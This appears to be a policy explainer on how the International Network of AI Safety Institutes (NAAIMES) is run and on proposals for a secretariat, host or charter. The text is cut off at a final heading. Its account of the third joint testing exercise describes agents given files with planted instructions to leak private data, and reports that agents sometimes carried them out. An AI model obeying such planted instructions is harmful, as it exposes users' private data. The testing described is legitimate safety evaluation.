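# Proposals to give the International Network of AI Safety Institutes a secretariat or charter

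## What is the Network, and who runs it today?

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a group of government bodies, from nine countries and the European Union, that test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and compare their methods. The members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES, in December 2025. In their own papers they mostly call it "the Network".

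The Network works through meetings, shared papers and joint tests. As far as the public record shows, it has no office, employees or money of its own, and its founding texts are two short declarations of intent. Policy researchers soon began suggesting ways to fill these gaps. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), has sections on a secretariat (a staff shared by all members), tiers of membership and joint funding. Whether a secretariat or charter would help depends first on what the members already manage without one.

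### What the institutes do, and why governments linked them

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests and studies advanced AI, mostly models that private companies build. The United Kingdom set up the first in November 2023. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before their release. They also point out that the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so its early access depends on the companies' goodwill.

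Other members have different jobs. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*, written when many institutes were still being set up, notes that the EU's AI Office enforces binding law, the EU AI Act, while the national institutes do not. The AI Office and Singapore's body must also balance safety against promoting innovation. The Network therefore includes both a regulator with legal powers and at least one body, Britain's, that can only make requests.

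The simplest reason for linking the institutes is that developers build and sell AI across borders. When governments agreed to link them in May 2024, the UK government presented the plan as a way to reach a common understanding of AI safety and to align research, standards and testing. *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* (2024), a fact sheet from NIST, the US standards agency, added the more commercial aims of sparing members duplicate work and avoiding "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". There is also a technical reason to coordinate, since the Network's first joint test showed that small differences in method can affect results. Two institutes could therefore test the same model and disagree only because they had set up their tests differently.

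The essay *Safer together*, on the OECD's AI policy website, called the Network one of the most promising initiatives for coordinating across borders, but questioned whether a collaborative body can govern a technology so closely tied to national security and competitiveness.

### The two founding texts

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, leaders representing ten countries and the EU endorsed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The leaders declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They said steps toward it might include sharing information about models and their risks, monitoring harms and incidents, and building tests and data sets together. They also intended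 to define priorities and report progress, but did not settle who would do either. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, therefore urged members to start working out objectives, deliverables and timelines before their first meeting.

That meeting opened in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, with the US Departments of Commerce and State as hosts. Ten members joined:

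- Australia
- Canada
- the European Union
- France
- Japan
- Kenya
- South Korea
- Singapore
- the United Kingdom
- the United States

The list was unchanged in July 2026. Germany and Italy endorsed the Seoul text but did not join individually, though both belong to the EU, which is a member. Kenya joined without having endorsed the text.

World leaders had put their names to the Seoul text, but the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) came from the leadership of the institutes and offices. They described the Network as "a forum" and chose four areas of work: research, testing, guidance (which includes shared ways of interpreting test results) and inclusion (sharing information and tools with countries at all levels of development). In each area, the members only "plan" to act, with the qualifier "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The most concrete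 items, joint testing exercises and the sharing of results from domestic tests, follow the words "may include".

On a strict reading, a member could skip every meeting and share nothing without breaching either text. Neither text sets rules for making decisions, admitting or removing members, or handling disputes, and neither provides for a chair, staff, a budget or a headquarters.

The Network began with a chair, but only the American fact sheet mentions the position. In it, NIST announced that the US institute would be the "inaugural Chair" and that members would discuss "additional details of governance, structure, and meeting cadence" in San Francisco. The members have not published any decisions on those details.

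### The new name and the later meetings

The institutes' directors met in Vancouver in 2025, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The Australian Department of Industry listed representatives of nine members, not including Kenya. Earlier that year, the British institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

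The Network also dropped "safety" from its name in the first week of December 2025, when members met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, reported the new name on 8 December from a draft document they had seen. The UK government confirmed it the next day in a press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which also announced that the United Kingdom was becoming Network Coordinator.

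Officials called the change a re-focus on the science of measurement and evaluation, but the stated purpose changed too. The 2024 mission statement was about understanding and reducing the risks of advanced AI. The British announcement was about trust, adoption and jobs, and the word "safety" appears in it only as part of the old name. The American account went further from the original purpose. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part to further practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A body with no charter can shift its purpose like this at a single meeting, which suits members who want the change but leaves the others with no agreed text to hold them to.

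Members planned to meet in New Delhi, at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, to compare lessons and agree on priorities for the next phase. In July 2026 they met in Seoul, again alongside ICML, with industry and civil society groups present. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) identifies further best practices as the next task, particularly for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

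The Network met in Vancouver, San Diego, New Delhi and Seoul, each time alongside a larger event. This is cheap and puts the right experts in the same city, but it also means that conference organisers and summit hosts largely decide when the members meet.

### Secretariat, host, chair and charter

Proposals to change these arrangements use a few terms that are easy to confuse. An amateur football league has small-scale examples of everything they describe.

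A secretariat is a staff that works for all of an organization's members and takes orders from no single one. It prepares meetings, keeps records and runs common projects.

A host is the country or organisation that gives a secretariat its offices, employment contracts and legal cover. The secretariat's staff might sit in one member's offices and be on that member's payroll while still working for all the members.

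A chair leads the members' discussions, usually for a fixed term. With a rotating chair, members take turns in the role, as when a different club's president runs a league's meetings each year.

A charter is a founding document that sets out a body's purpose, membership, decision rules and offices. It may be legally binding or only record what the members have agreed. A league's rulebook serves the same purpose when it states how a new club gets in and how many votes it takes to change the rules.

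### Who does the work

The title of Network Coordinator does not exactly match any of these. The UK government described the role as "helping shape" rigorous approaches to measurement and published no list of duties. Two months later, in the February 2026 paper *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, UK AISI committed to leading the work of turning the members' discussions into detailed best-practice documents, the first of which came out in July. UK AISI also wrote public accounts of the San Diego and Seoul meetings. Drafting and record-keeping are a secretariat's work, but here the staff of one member institute did them, and that institute had its own views on the contents.

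It is less clear who convenes the Network's meetings. The United States hosted in San Francisco, as chair, and again in San Diego, through CAISI. The British account of the 2026 Seoul meeting does not name a host. No one has publicly explained whether the Coordinator replaced the chair or works alongside one. The United States' title of "inaugural" chair implies that a second would follow, but the December 2025 announcement does not mention the position.

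Members who volunteer do most of the drafting. Australia and Canada led a research agenda on AI-generated content, and Singapore and the United Kingdom published the results of the third joint testing exercise. Members divided the writing on the questions left open after San Diego. Singapore took the testing of whole AI systems, France took how to set priorities when resources are short, and Canada took what evaluators should disclose. Canada's piece, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from its federal industry department (ISED), credits the EU AI Office's Safety Unit with another post in the series.

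The results appear on the members' own websites. The Canadian government hosts the mission statement, Singapore's institute hosts the 2026 best-practice guide, and the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) summarises that guide and directs readers to a British page. UK AISI abbreviates the Network's name as NAAIMES, while the Canadian department writes "AAIMES Network". This difference is harmless in itself, but a common office would normally standardise the name.

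The Network has not published a voting rule. Its members seem to work by consensus, and they publish what they cannot agree on as open questions. In San Diego, for instance, they accepted that standard templates for test reports are useful, but participants could not agree on how flexible the templates should be, so they listed that as an open question. A member can therefore probably keep a point out of the agreed list just by objecting.

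Some texts instead list their supporters individually. Those listed in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* commit only to using it as a reference when they plan their work. A member that disliked such a text could presumably leave its name off without stopping the others.

Members with drafts ready can set the starting point for consensus, which gives them more influence than others. NIST observed that the preliminary consensus from San Diego reflected many of CAISI's ongoing efforts, including its draft guidance on automated testing. The Network's July guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), builds most notably on that American draft.

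### How long the Coordinator serves, and what remains unpublished

The only public sign that the Coordinator has a fixed term is a phrase in UK AISI's February post, which refers to the United Kingdom's role "in 2026". That may mean a one-year term, or it may equally describe the year's plans. As of early December 2026, no member had announced a successor for 2027, an extension of the British role, or a procedure for choosing between the two. The timing is awkward because Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026) reported on 9 November that the American centre, the Network's first chair, had no head.

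The Network has published no terms of reference, budget or staff list, though other groups of governments do publish such things. For example, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) issued its *Terms of Reference* (2022) after its council approved the revised text in Tokyo. The cover gives an email address for GPAI's secretariat.

The only large sum that members have announced together is the more than $11 million that governments and foundations pledged at the San Francisco launch. It was for research on AI-generated content, not for running the Network, and it did not form a common budget. According to NIST, the American share was to go through the US aid agency, the Australian share through Australia's national science agency and the Korean share through South Korea's own institute.

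Members may have unpublished rules. The draft that Hersey and Yoo saw in December 2025 shows that at least some internal papers circulate before any announcement. But outsiders cannot use an unpublished rule to tell who will be coordinating the Network in January 2027.

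## What work would a secretariat do?

Two groups proposed duties for a secretariat before the Network's first meeting in November 2024. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, listed eleven duties, which its researchers repeated in *Safer together*. IAPS proposed fewer and wanted a "modest" office that would not become a centre of power in its own right. The table sorts both lists by the kind of staff each duty needs.

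| Level | The Future Society | IAPS |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | Organise meetings, draft terms of reference, manage the admission of members, secure funding, represent the Network abroad | Organise meetings, act as the contact point for other international bodies |
| Coordination of projects | Align research agendas, run working groups, coordinate joint research, share expertise, connect research with policy | Pass information and advice between members, keep joint projects going |
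| Technical work by the secretariat's own staff | Standardise evaluations, if the staff write the methods themselves | None |

Some of these duties could be classified differently. Standardising evaluations is coordination if the institutes write the methods and the office only collects comments. Admitting a member and speaking for the Network are political acts, even though they look administrative, so staff could prepare them but the members would still have to decide. Neither group asked for an office that tests AI models itself.

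IAPS also proposed two kinds of working group. Standing groups would work on lasting priorities, such as monitoring AI incidents, while project groups would each produce one thing, such as a new test, and then dissolve. The Network's joint testing exercises resemble project groups, and members have run them without a secretariat.

### The third joint testing exercise

There have been three of these exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to record what each institute did. (Adan also co-wrote the IAPS proposals.) In the November 2024 pilot, the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested one model, Llama 3.1 405B, on three benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. In February 2025, Singapore and Japan led tests of two models in ten languages, and the United Kingdom led a part on cybersecurity.

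The third exercise, from July 2025, tested AI agents. All ten members except the United States took part, although one strand used testing code from the US institute. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the Network's largest exercise so far. The aim was to learn how to test agents, not to rank them, and the report identifies the models only by the letters A to F.

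Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents each received 156 tasks in English and in eight other languages, along with simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to send someone's private data to a third party. A further group was harmless but easy to mishandle, such as posting a batch of tweets when one of them contained a password. Human annotators and two other AI models marked each attempt as pass or fail.

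Agent A, the larger model, passed between 33% and 57% of its tasks, depending on the language, and agent B passed between 14% and 35%. The best scores in the second exercise, which tested conversation, had reached about 99%, though the models and tasks were different. The agents' pass rates reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent also failed if it could not complete a harmless task, which happened about 30% of the time in English. But the Canadian team found that agents sometimes looked safer in Farsi than in English, apparently because they lacked the skill to carry out the planted instructions. The team expects them to become less safe as their Farsi improves.

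The AI judges disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

The United Kingdom led the cybersecurity strand. Three institutes ran two openly available models on 119 hacking puzzles from two public benchmarks and changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than any setting did. Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could read and write produced almost no extra successes. The teams also found many faults in the tests. On one benchmark, a keyword search found signs of a fault in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail.

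### Who did the work at each step

**Choosing tasks.** The fraud and leakage strand took most of its tasks from public benchmarks. France contributed one of these, and Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. Few public tests for agents existed, so the team rewrote some chatbot questions as instructions and built many of the tools by hand. A permanent office could have kept a bank of tasks for later exercises to reuse. It would still have needed ideas from members, since Kenya's tasks drew on local details such as the mobile-money service M-Pesa.

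A secretariat would have changed little about how test settings were fixed, because the lead institutes already had working software and people who knew it. Singapore ran all the main tests in its strand on its own platform, Moonshot, which kept the settings uniform. France and Korea added variations. In the cybersecurity strand, the United Kingdom, the EU AI Office and Australia first ran the same baseline, with ten attempts at each puzzle, to make sure that their set-ups matched. The British institute also suggested code for fitting the models to Inspect, its testing software.

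**Translating.** The institutes translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools, mostly by machine, and native speakers then checked the results. Because the tools are computer code, some failed when a translator changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool. Seah and colleagues recommend more detailed instructions with worked examples. One project manager in a central office could have written those instructions and checked every language against them before the tests began, though the office could not have supplied the Farsi and Kiswahili speakers.

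Singapore extracted the logs of each agent's actions and sent them to the other institutes with instructions for marking them. Six institutes divided the analysis for the cybersecurity strand. This worked well enough for one project, but a permanent secretariat could also have kept an archive, so that a team in 2027 could re-mark the 2025 runs with a better judge.

**Reconciling scores.** Each institute marked its own languages, and Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's marking of the English tasks. Annotators still disagreed about borderline cases, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some forced every case into a pass or a fail, while others more readily marked cases as impossible to assess. The institutes discussed many of these disagreements, but the published figures do not fully match. The Canadian section gives agent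 A's pass rate in English as 57.1%, and the French section gives it as 60%, possibly because the two teams counted unassessable cases differently. A central office could have calculated every figure from one master sheet.

**Publishing.** The two lead institutes published the report with a more serious error in its cybersecurity part. The detailed analysis found that a higher "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random, made model E perform worse and barely affected model F, but the recommendations at the end give the opposite result. An editor responsible for the whole report would probably have caught this, though a co-author might also have caught it with one more careful reading.

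An office could therefore have added mostly project management and editing. Even without one, the members carried some lessons from one exercise to the next. After the second exercise, annotators asked not to see the AI judges' verdicts alongside their own marking sheets. Singapore led that exercise and the third one, where it made the change.

A secretariat might have made more difference to who ran the tests. Adan and colleagues found that the lead institutes ran the models in all three exercises. Canada and Kenya have no recorded model runs, and Singapore ran Kenya's ten tasks on its behalf. The reports may leave out some work, and they do not show whether Canada and Kenya wanted a larger part. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one strand. An office that only arranged meetings would not achieve this. An office with its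 own computing budget could, but Singapore could do it more cheaply by giving other institutes accounts on Moonshot.

Adan and colleagues found no fourth exercise by October 2026, but two members continued the work as a pair without needing a secretariat. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes how the Singaporean and Korean institutes tested agents on 12 routine office and web tasks, such as setting up a new employee, after the third exercise had shown that agents mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is attacking them. A permanent office might have kept a timetable of exercises for all members, but the members had meanwhile turned to written guidance, and the office would presumably have done the same.

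### The best-practice document of July 2026

That guidance is a second test of what the Network can produce without an office. The British coordinator led the drafting, and the members finished a guide of about 18 pages seven months after their talks in San Diego, which is quick for ten governments.

NAAIMES advises evaluators to use separate sets of questions for adjusting prompts and for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjusting prompts and 20–30% for the final score. It also recommends comparing AI judges with human markers on a sample of answers, and saving complete logs together with the model version and settings. These steps address problems familiar from the third exercise.

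The guide is also narrow, covering only existing automated tests, mainly of what a model can do. It leaves out how to build new tests, probe a model's safeguards and test agents. Agent testing was the subject of the Network's largest exercise, but the guide refers readers to an American draft and work by outside researchers for that topic. It also leaves out how to interpret results, although the Network's 2024 mission statement included shared approaches to interpretation among its aims.

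A secretariat could keep the guide up to date. Tests of AI become outdated quickly, and revising old guidance is an easy job to drop when the coordinator changes. A secretariat would not necessarily have produced a broader guide because, as UK AISI wrote in February, there was not yet a scientific consensus on best practice for testing whole AI systems.

### An information clearing house

The most ambitious duty that IAPS discusses is acting as a clearing house, which would receive information from each institute and pass it on to the others. IAPS suggested this for a later, more developed Network. In the meantime, institutes could share much of their information informally or in pairs.

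The work a secretariat could do depends on what the institutes are willing to share. IAPS based its list of low-risk items on work later published in full as *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025). For any item that would be useful to share, Thurnherr asks whether it could contain a company's sensitive property, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security. If the answer to both questions is no, the institutes should share the item by default. If either answer is yes, they should keep it from the Network, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. They should decide unclear cases individually.

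This gives three groups:

- **Share by default:** lessons from setting up an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, and definitions of an AI incident.
- **Decide case by case:** early research, forecasts of AI capabilities, detailed testing methods, and test results once a model is on the market.
- **Withhold:** test results and model access before release, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, and secrets such as a model's weights (the numbers that make it work).

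The first group hardly needs a clearing house, because institutes can put most of it on a website, as the British and Singaporean institutes already do with Inspect and Moonshot. The third group is too sensitive to share through one. A clearing house would mainly be useful for the second group, for example when an institute wants to show its peers a method for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities without publishing it.

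IAPS suggests secure protocols for such exchanges and compares them to the role it says the Financial Action Task Force plays for national units that investigate money laundering, but it does not describe how they would work. In a simple version, the institute that owned a file would label it and name the institutes allowed to read it. The clearing house would check that no agreement with a company forbade the transfer, send the file encrypted and record who opened it. The recipients would promise not to pass it on. A more cautious design would leave every file with its owner. The clearing house would only forward requests and keep an index of who had tested what, so a break-in there would expose only the index.

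Either version needs an agreed rule on what to share. The members do not have one, and they listed this as an open question in February 2026. In July, Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, with exceptions for material such as data on biological or cyber weapons and methods for defeating a model's safeguards. This is a sensible start, but only one member's view. Until the others accept a similar rule, staff at a clearing house would have to ask the owner about nearly every file, which the institutes can already do by email.

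### Access to unreleased models

Some AI companies let particular institutes test models before release. A secretariat could in theory arrange this for the whole Network. More institutes could then test each model, and companies would deal with one office and one set of procedures. IAPS saw these benefits but advised against the idea for the time being, for three reasons:

- Information about unreleased models is highly sensitive, and some members may protect it less well than others.
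- The companies, and the British and American institutes that already have access, probably prefer private arrangements.
- The Network cannot put pressure on a company. IAPS thought that companies cooperated with London and Washington largely because they operated under those governments' jurisdiction.

Thurnherr likewise puts access before release in the group to withhold.

In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute, as Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). It was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to Kelly in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that OpenAI might also hold back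 new models. If companies can turn away Britain's institute, they could more easily turn away a small secretariat.

Governments had more success. CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department allowed Anthropic in June to release its Mythos 5 model to some "trusted partners". The EU's cybersecurity agency obtained the same model after Brussels negotiated for it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The Network had no reported role in either case.

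The same events weaken another part of the IAPS case. An institute that loses access under a private arrangement has no alternative, though such arrangements looked like the safe option in 2024. Members could ask for access together. They would have leverage if several of them were ready to restrict the sale of untested models, but that leverage would come from their national laws, and a secretariat would only pass on the request.

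The security objection also still applies, since a central office with access to every company's unreleased models would be an obvious target for spies. The office could avoid most of that risk by leaving the testing to the institutes that have access and circulating an agreed summary once the model was public. Thurnherr lists such results among those to be decided case by case.

### Which duties need permanent staff?

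A well-resourced coordinator can organise meetings, keep records, run a drafting process and lead a test. The United Kingdom and Singapore have already done most of this, but they pay for it from their own budgets. IAPS argued that a secretariat would relieve individual institutes of that pressure. This would happen only if other members helped to pay for the secretariat.

Permanent staff make more sense for work that must continue after any one project ends or coordinator leaves, such as maintaining a task bank, an archive of logs and an up-to-date guide. One or two people could probably do this work, wherever they were based. A clearing house would also need permanent staff, because institutes would hesitate to send confidential files to an office that moved to another government every year or two.

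Someone neutral should settle disputes over scores, but this could be a member that had not led the exercise rather than a permanent body. Admitting members and representing the Network depend mainly on authority, which the members would have to grant to either a coordinator or a secretariat.

The case for technical staff is the weakest, since the institutes already employ the engineers and native speakers, and a central team would compete with them for scarce people. The members lack a guarantee that work will survive a change of personnel or priorities. The lessons of the second exercise informed the third because Singapore led both. If Singapore had left in between, the other members would have had a published report and whatever files Singapore chose to hand over.

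## Should one country, each member in turn, or an international organisation host it?

The Network is not a legal entity, so it cannot sign an employment contract or rent an office. Even a secretariat of one or two people would need a host to employ them. The host would decide their pay and promotion and keep their files, which would give it some influence over their work even if it never gave them instructions.

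The Future Society put forward three options in 2024: one member country permanently, each member in turn, or an international organisation such as the UN or the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD compares and coordinates the policies of 38 mostly wealthy countries. IAPS preferred a mixture of fixed and rotating positions.

### A permanent office in one country

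If one country hosted the secretariat, its institute would employ the Network's staff indefinitely. Their line manager would work for the host government, and the other members would instruct them through a chair or a committee. Without handovers, the same people could maintain the archive and the guidance for years.

According to *Safer together*, this model offers stability, long-term planning and the use of the host's existing offices and contacts. The paper lists perceived bias as a drawback, because the host might dominate the agenda and some regions might then hold back from taking part.

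The essay compares a secretariat inside a national institute to the World Bank, which makes the arrangement look more neutral than it would be. The World Bank has its headquarters in Washington, but it is an international organisation with its own employees. Staff inside a national institute would depend far more directly on their host. The members could instead set up a separate legal body in the host country, but that would take a lot of legal work for a very small office.

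IAPS considered two candidates for a single host, the British institute because of its resources and the American one because most leading AI companies are in the United States. The Centre for Future Generations listed £100 million for the British institute, with funding secured until 2030, and $10 million for the American one in 2024/25. Since then, the American institute's purpose has changed and its head has left, and a secretariat employed by the institute would have gone through both changes. Britain has been steadier, but a future government could change course.

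The closest precedent is the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on the risks of advanced AI that governments commissioned at the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. The British institute provided the secretariat. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, independent experts wrote it, and an advisory panel of government nominees commented on drafts. Britain therefore employed the organisers without controlling the conclusions. The arrangement survived a change of government in London and the renaming of the institute, and full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026.

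The Network could copy this separation only if the British coordinator gave up either organising the drafting of guidance or contributing its own views. The report also had an independent chair with a strong reputation, which the Network lacks.

The precedent also has limits. The report reviews published research, so its organisers did not have to protect other governments' confidential test results. Although the report had an independent chair, IAPS described it as "led by the UK AISI". Being seen as British-led hardly matters for a scientific review, but it might matter more if an office in London had to tell another government that its test scores were wrong.

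### An office that moves with the chair

With a rotating secretariat, the country chairing the network would staff it from its own civil service. The staff would answer to their directors and ministers and, less directly, to the other members. At the end of the term they would return to other jobs and hand their files to a new team in another country. This is close to the present arrangement, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, if that role eventually passes to another member.

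*Safer together* argues that rotation shares the work, gives each region a turn at setting the agenda and lets hosts contribute their own specialities. But each host can also change the priorities, and frequent transitions could cause what the essay calls institutional "memory loss" and slow long-term projects.

The essay's example is the G7, a group of seven large democracies in which the EU also takes part. The G7 has no permanent secretariat. A different country holds the presidency each year, and that country's officials organise the meetings.

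The G7 can move early. Its ministers discussed the international governance of AI in Japan in 2016, well before most governments took an interest. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) describes their meetings as a catalyst for the OECD's AI principles of 2019, which the larger G20 then drew on for its own. The paper argues that small groups of like-minded governments can act quickly and avoid watering down their recommendations.

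Canada proposed an international panel on AI during its G7 presidency, and France took up the idea when its turn came. The project survived the handover, but it was lucky that the presidency passed from one enthusiastic leader to another. The two got on well, and both wanted their countries to have a leading role in AI. The United States stayed out until 2020, when it joined partly to shape the project. It had the name changed because the Trump administration disliked the resemblance to the UN's climate panel.

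G7 projects that last tend to get permanent staff at another organisation. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and by 1992 FATF had a secretariat at the OECD. Canada and France's panel became the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which also got a secretariat at the OECD. The OECD now handles follow-up for the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, which came out of the G7's Hiroshima process. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's Secretary-General, said that 25 organisations in nine countries had submitted accounts of how they manage AI risks, according to a transcript in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

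The G7 manages without its own secretariat partly because it can use another organisation's. Its experience is good evidence for rotating the chair, but much weaker evidence for rotating the staff who keep the records.

Rotation among the Network's ten members would also be slow, since each would host only once a decade with one-year terms, or once every twenty years with two-year terms. Some members might have to decline. Kenya, for example, relied on Singapore to run its tasks in the third joint exercise and might not want to pay for an international office. If only four or five of the richer institutes took turns, much of the promised geographic balance would disappear.

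Overlapping terms would help preserve knowledge of what the members had agreed. GPAI used to have three chairs at once, with the incoming and outgoing countries supporting the current one. The Network could likewise name the 2028 coordinator at the start of 2027 and have it work with the 2027 coordinator for a year. Confidential files would still be a problem, because every handover would move them to another government's computers, under different security rules and different laws on public access to documents. After a few terms, several governments could be holding copies.

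### A fixed core with rotating members

The IAPS model is meant to keep some continuity without giving the office to one country. The institutes with the most developed organisations, which IAPS in 2024 expected to be the British and American ones, would hold a few permanent positions. One to three other core members would join them temporarily. Less advanced members and observers could give input but not hold positions. More positions would rotate as other institutes matured.

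One person per country would make an office of three to five people. IAPS does not specify who would employ them. The simplest arrangement would be secondment, in which each institute lends an employee and keeps paying the salary. No institute would have to send money abroad, and if the staff stayed at their usual desks, the Network would hardly need a host. When a rotating member left, staff from the permanent members would still know how the office worked.

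It is less clear who would be in charge, because IAPS does not propose a head of the office. It also calls the staff "representatives" of their countries, although they are supposed to serve all the members equally. If the British and American representatives disagreed about an agenda, the members would need a chair who could settle the matter. The members could also require secondees to follow only the Network's instructions while they worked for it. But secondees who expected to return home in two years would still have a reason to please their employers there, who would decide on their next promotion.

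The plan's choice of permanent members looks worse now than when it was proposed. If the Network had adopted the plan in San Francisco, one of the two core members would now be an institute without a leader. Singapore, which has since led much of the joint testing, would have had only a temporary position. It might be better to give the longer terms to institutes that have recently done a lot of the common work, and to review the list about every three years.

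GPAI's experience is another reason to be wary of giving founders a privileged role. Canada and France ran the centres that supported its experts, and Brookings found that other members felt little ownership because they thought those two countries were in control. The comparison is inexact because the centres oversaw GPAI's substantive work, while IAPS wanted an office that mainly arranged meetings and passed on information. Still, the office would help decide what went on the agenda, and eight of the ten members would have no permanent place in it.

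### The Global Partnership on AI at the OECD

An international organisation could employ the secretariat under its own staff rules, so no single member would be the employer. According to *Safer together*, such a host would bring credibility, contact with countries that have no institute, existing networks of AI experts, legal immunity and an established way of sharing costs. The paper also predicts that its procedures would be slow, that it would focus less on the most advanced AI because it has to balance many national interests, and that getting AI companies to share models would be harder.

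GPAI is a useful test because its 15 founding members included nine of the Network's ten members, all except Kenya. It started on 15 June 2020, and OECD (2020) announced the same day that the OECD would host the secretariat, with practical arrangements to follow within days. GPAI said it chose the OECD for the benefits of linking its technical projects with the OECD's work on AI policy.

The secretariat's staff belonged to the OECD but took instructions from GPAI. Under GPAI's 2022 terms of reference, an Executive Council of all the members met three times a year, gave the secretariat "substantive guidance and direction" and approved its three-year budgets. Between meetings, the staff regularly consulted the country in the chair. GPAI's publications had to state that GPAI was separate from the OECD and did not speak for it.

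On paper, GPAI had an independent membership and an efficient host. But the secretariat served only the governing bodies, and the terms kept it out of the experts' technical and substantive work. Canada and France set up and paid for separate centres in Montreal and Paris to support the experts, and Japan later added one in Tokyo. GPAI was therefore a hybrid, in which an international organisation handled administration and nationally funded centres supported the substantive work.

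Brookings identifies several reasons why this went badly:

- Member governments found it nearly impossible to give money to centres that belonged to other governments.
- The founders had attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. The secretariat's income was therefore uncertain, staff left frequently and the early momentum faded.
- The experts thought that they would be recommending policy, while the United States and some large European governments wanted them to produce practical tools.

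Meanwhile, the OECD's own group of AI experts was producing things governments could use, including a definition of AI and work on tracking incidents. This attracted people who wanted their work to have an effect. The Brookings account is very favourable to the OECD, and officials in Ottawa or Paris might describe events differently. GPAI clearly succeeded in growing, from 15 members to 29 in four years.

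GPAI's final crisis was caused by its hosting agreement, a memorandum between Canada, France and the OECD that expired in December 2023. Members tried to negotiate a replacement during 2023 and failed, according to GPAI's proposal for a merger (GPAI, 2024). They extended the old arrangement to 30 June 2024 while a working group that began with 18 members looked for a long-term solution.

The group proposed that GPAI either keep its structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or merge with the OECD's own AI programme and keep the GPAI name. The Executive Council chose the merger on 7 March and approved the final text on 26 June. Ministers then had two days to object, and the extension expired two days after that deadline. OECD (2024) announced the new partnership of 44 countries at a summit in New Delhi in early July.

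GPAI's main argument for the merger was efficiency, since one secretariat would replace two overlapping ones and members would pay less. The deadline must also have helped the case for merging, because moving out would have meant finding a new employer, offices and legal agreement within months.

The merged partnership works under OECD rules, and most of its secretariat's money comes from the OECD's core budget, but the members direct the programme. For a typical report, the secretariat drafts an outline, which goes to a steering group and then to the Plenary, the meeting of all the members. The staff then write the full text with the experts and return it to the Plenary for approval. The Plenary meets twice a year and receives papers three weeks in advance, though members can approve a text in writing between meetings.

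The OECD's procedure would take about six months if the outline went to one meeting and the finished report to the next. The Network needed seven months for its best-practice guide, so the procedure is not obviously slower than the institutes working by themselves. Agreement could be harder to reach, however, because the new GPAI needs a consensus among a much larger membership, whereas the old one could decide most matters by a two-thirds majority.

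GPAI would have had most of its troubles with any host. Voluntary funding and an unclear mission would have hurt an office in London or Singapore just as much, and two national centres did more than the OECD to make other members feel left out. The problem specific to the OECD was that it already had a team working on the same subject. The Network would face the same risk there, because the OECD runs a catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI and has recently asked developers to contribute open-source tools for testing it. A finance ministry would probably ask eventually why the OECD needed two groups working on AI evaluation.

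### The Financial Action Task Force

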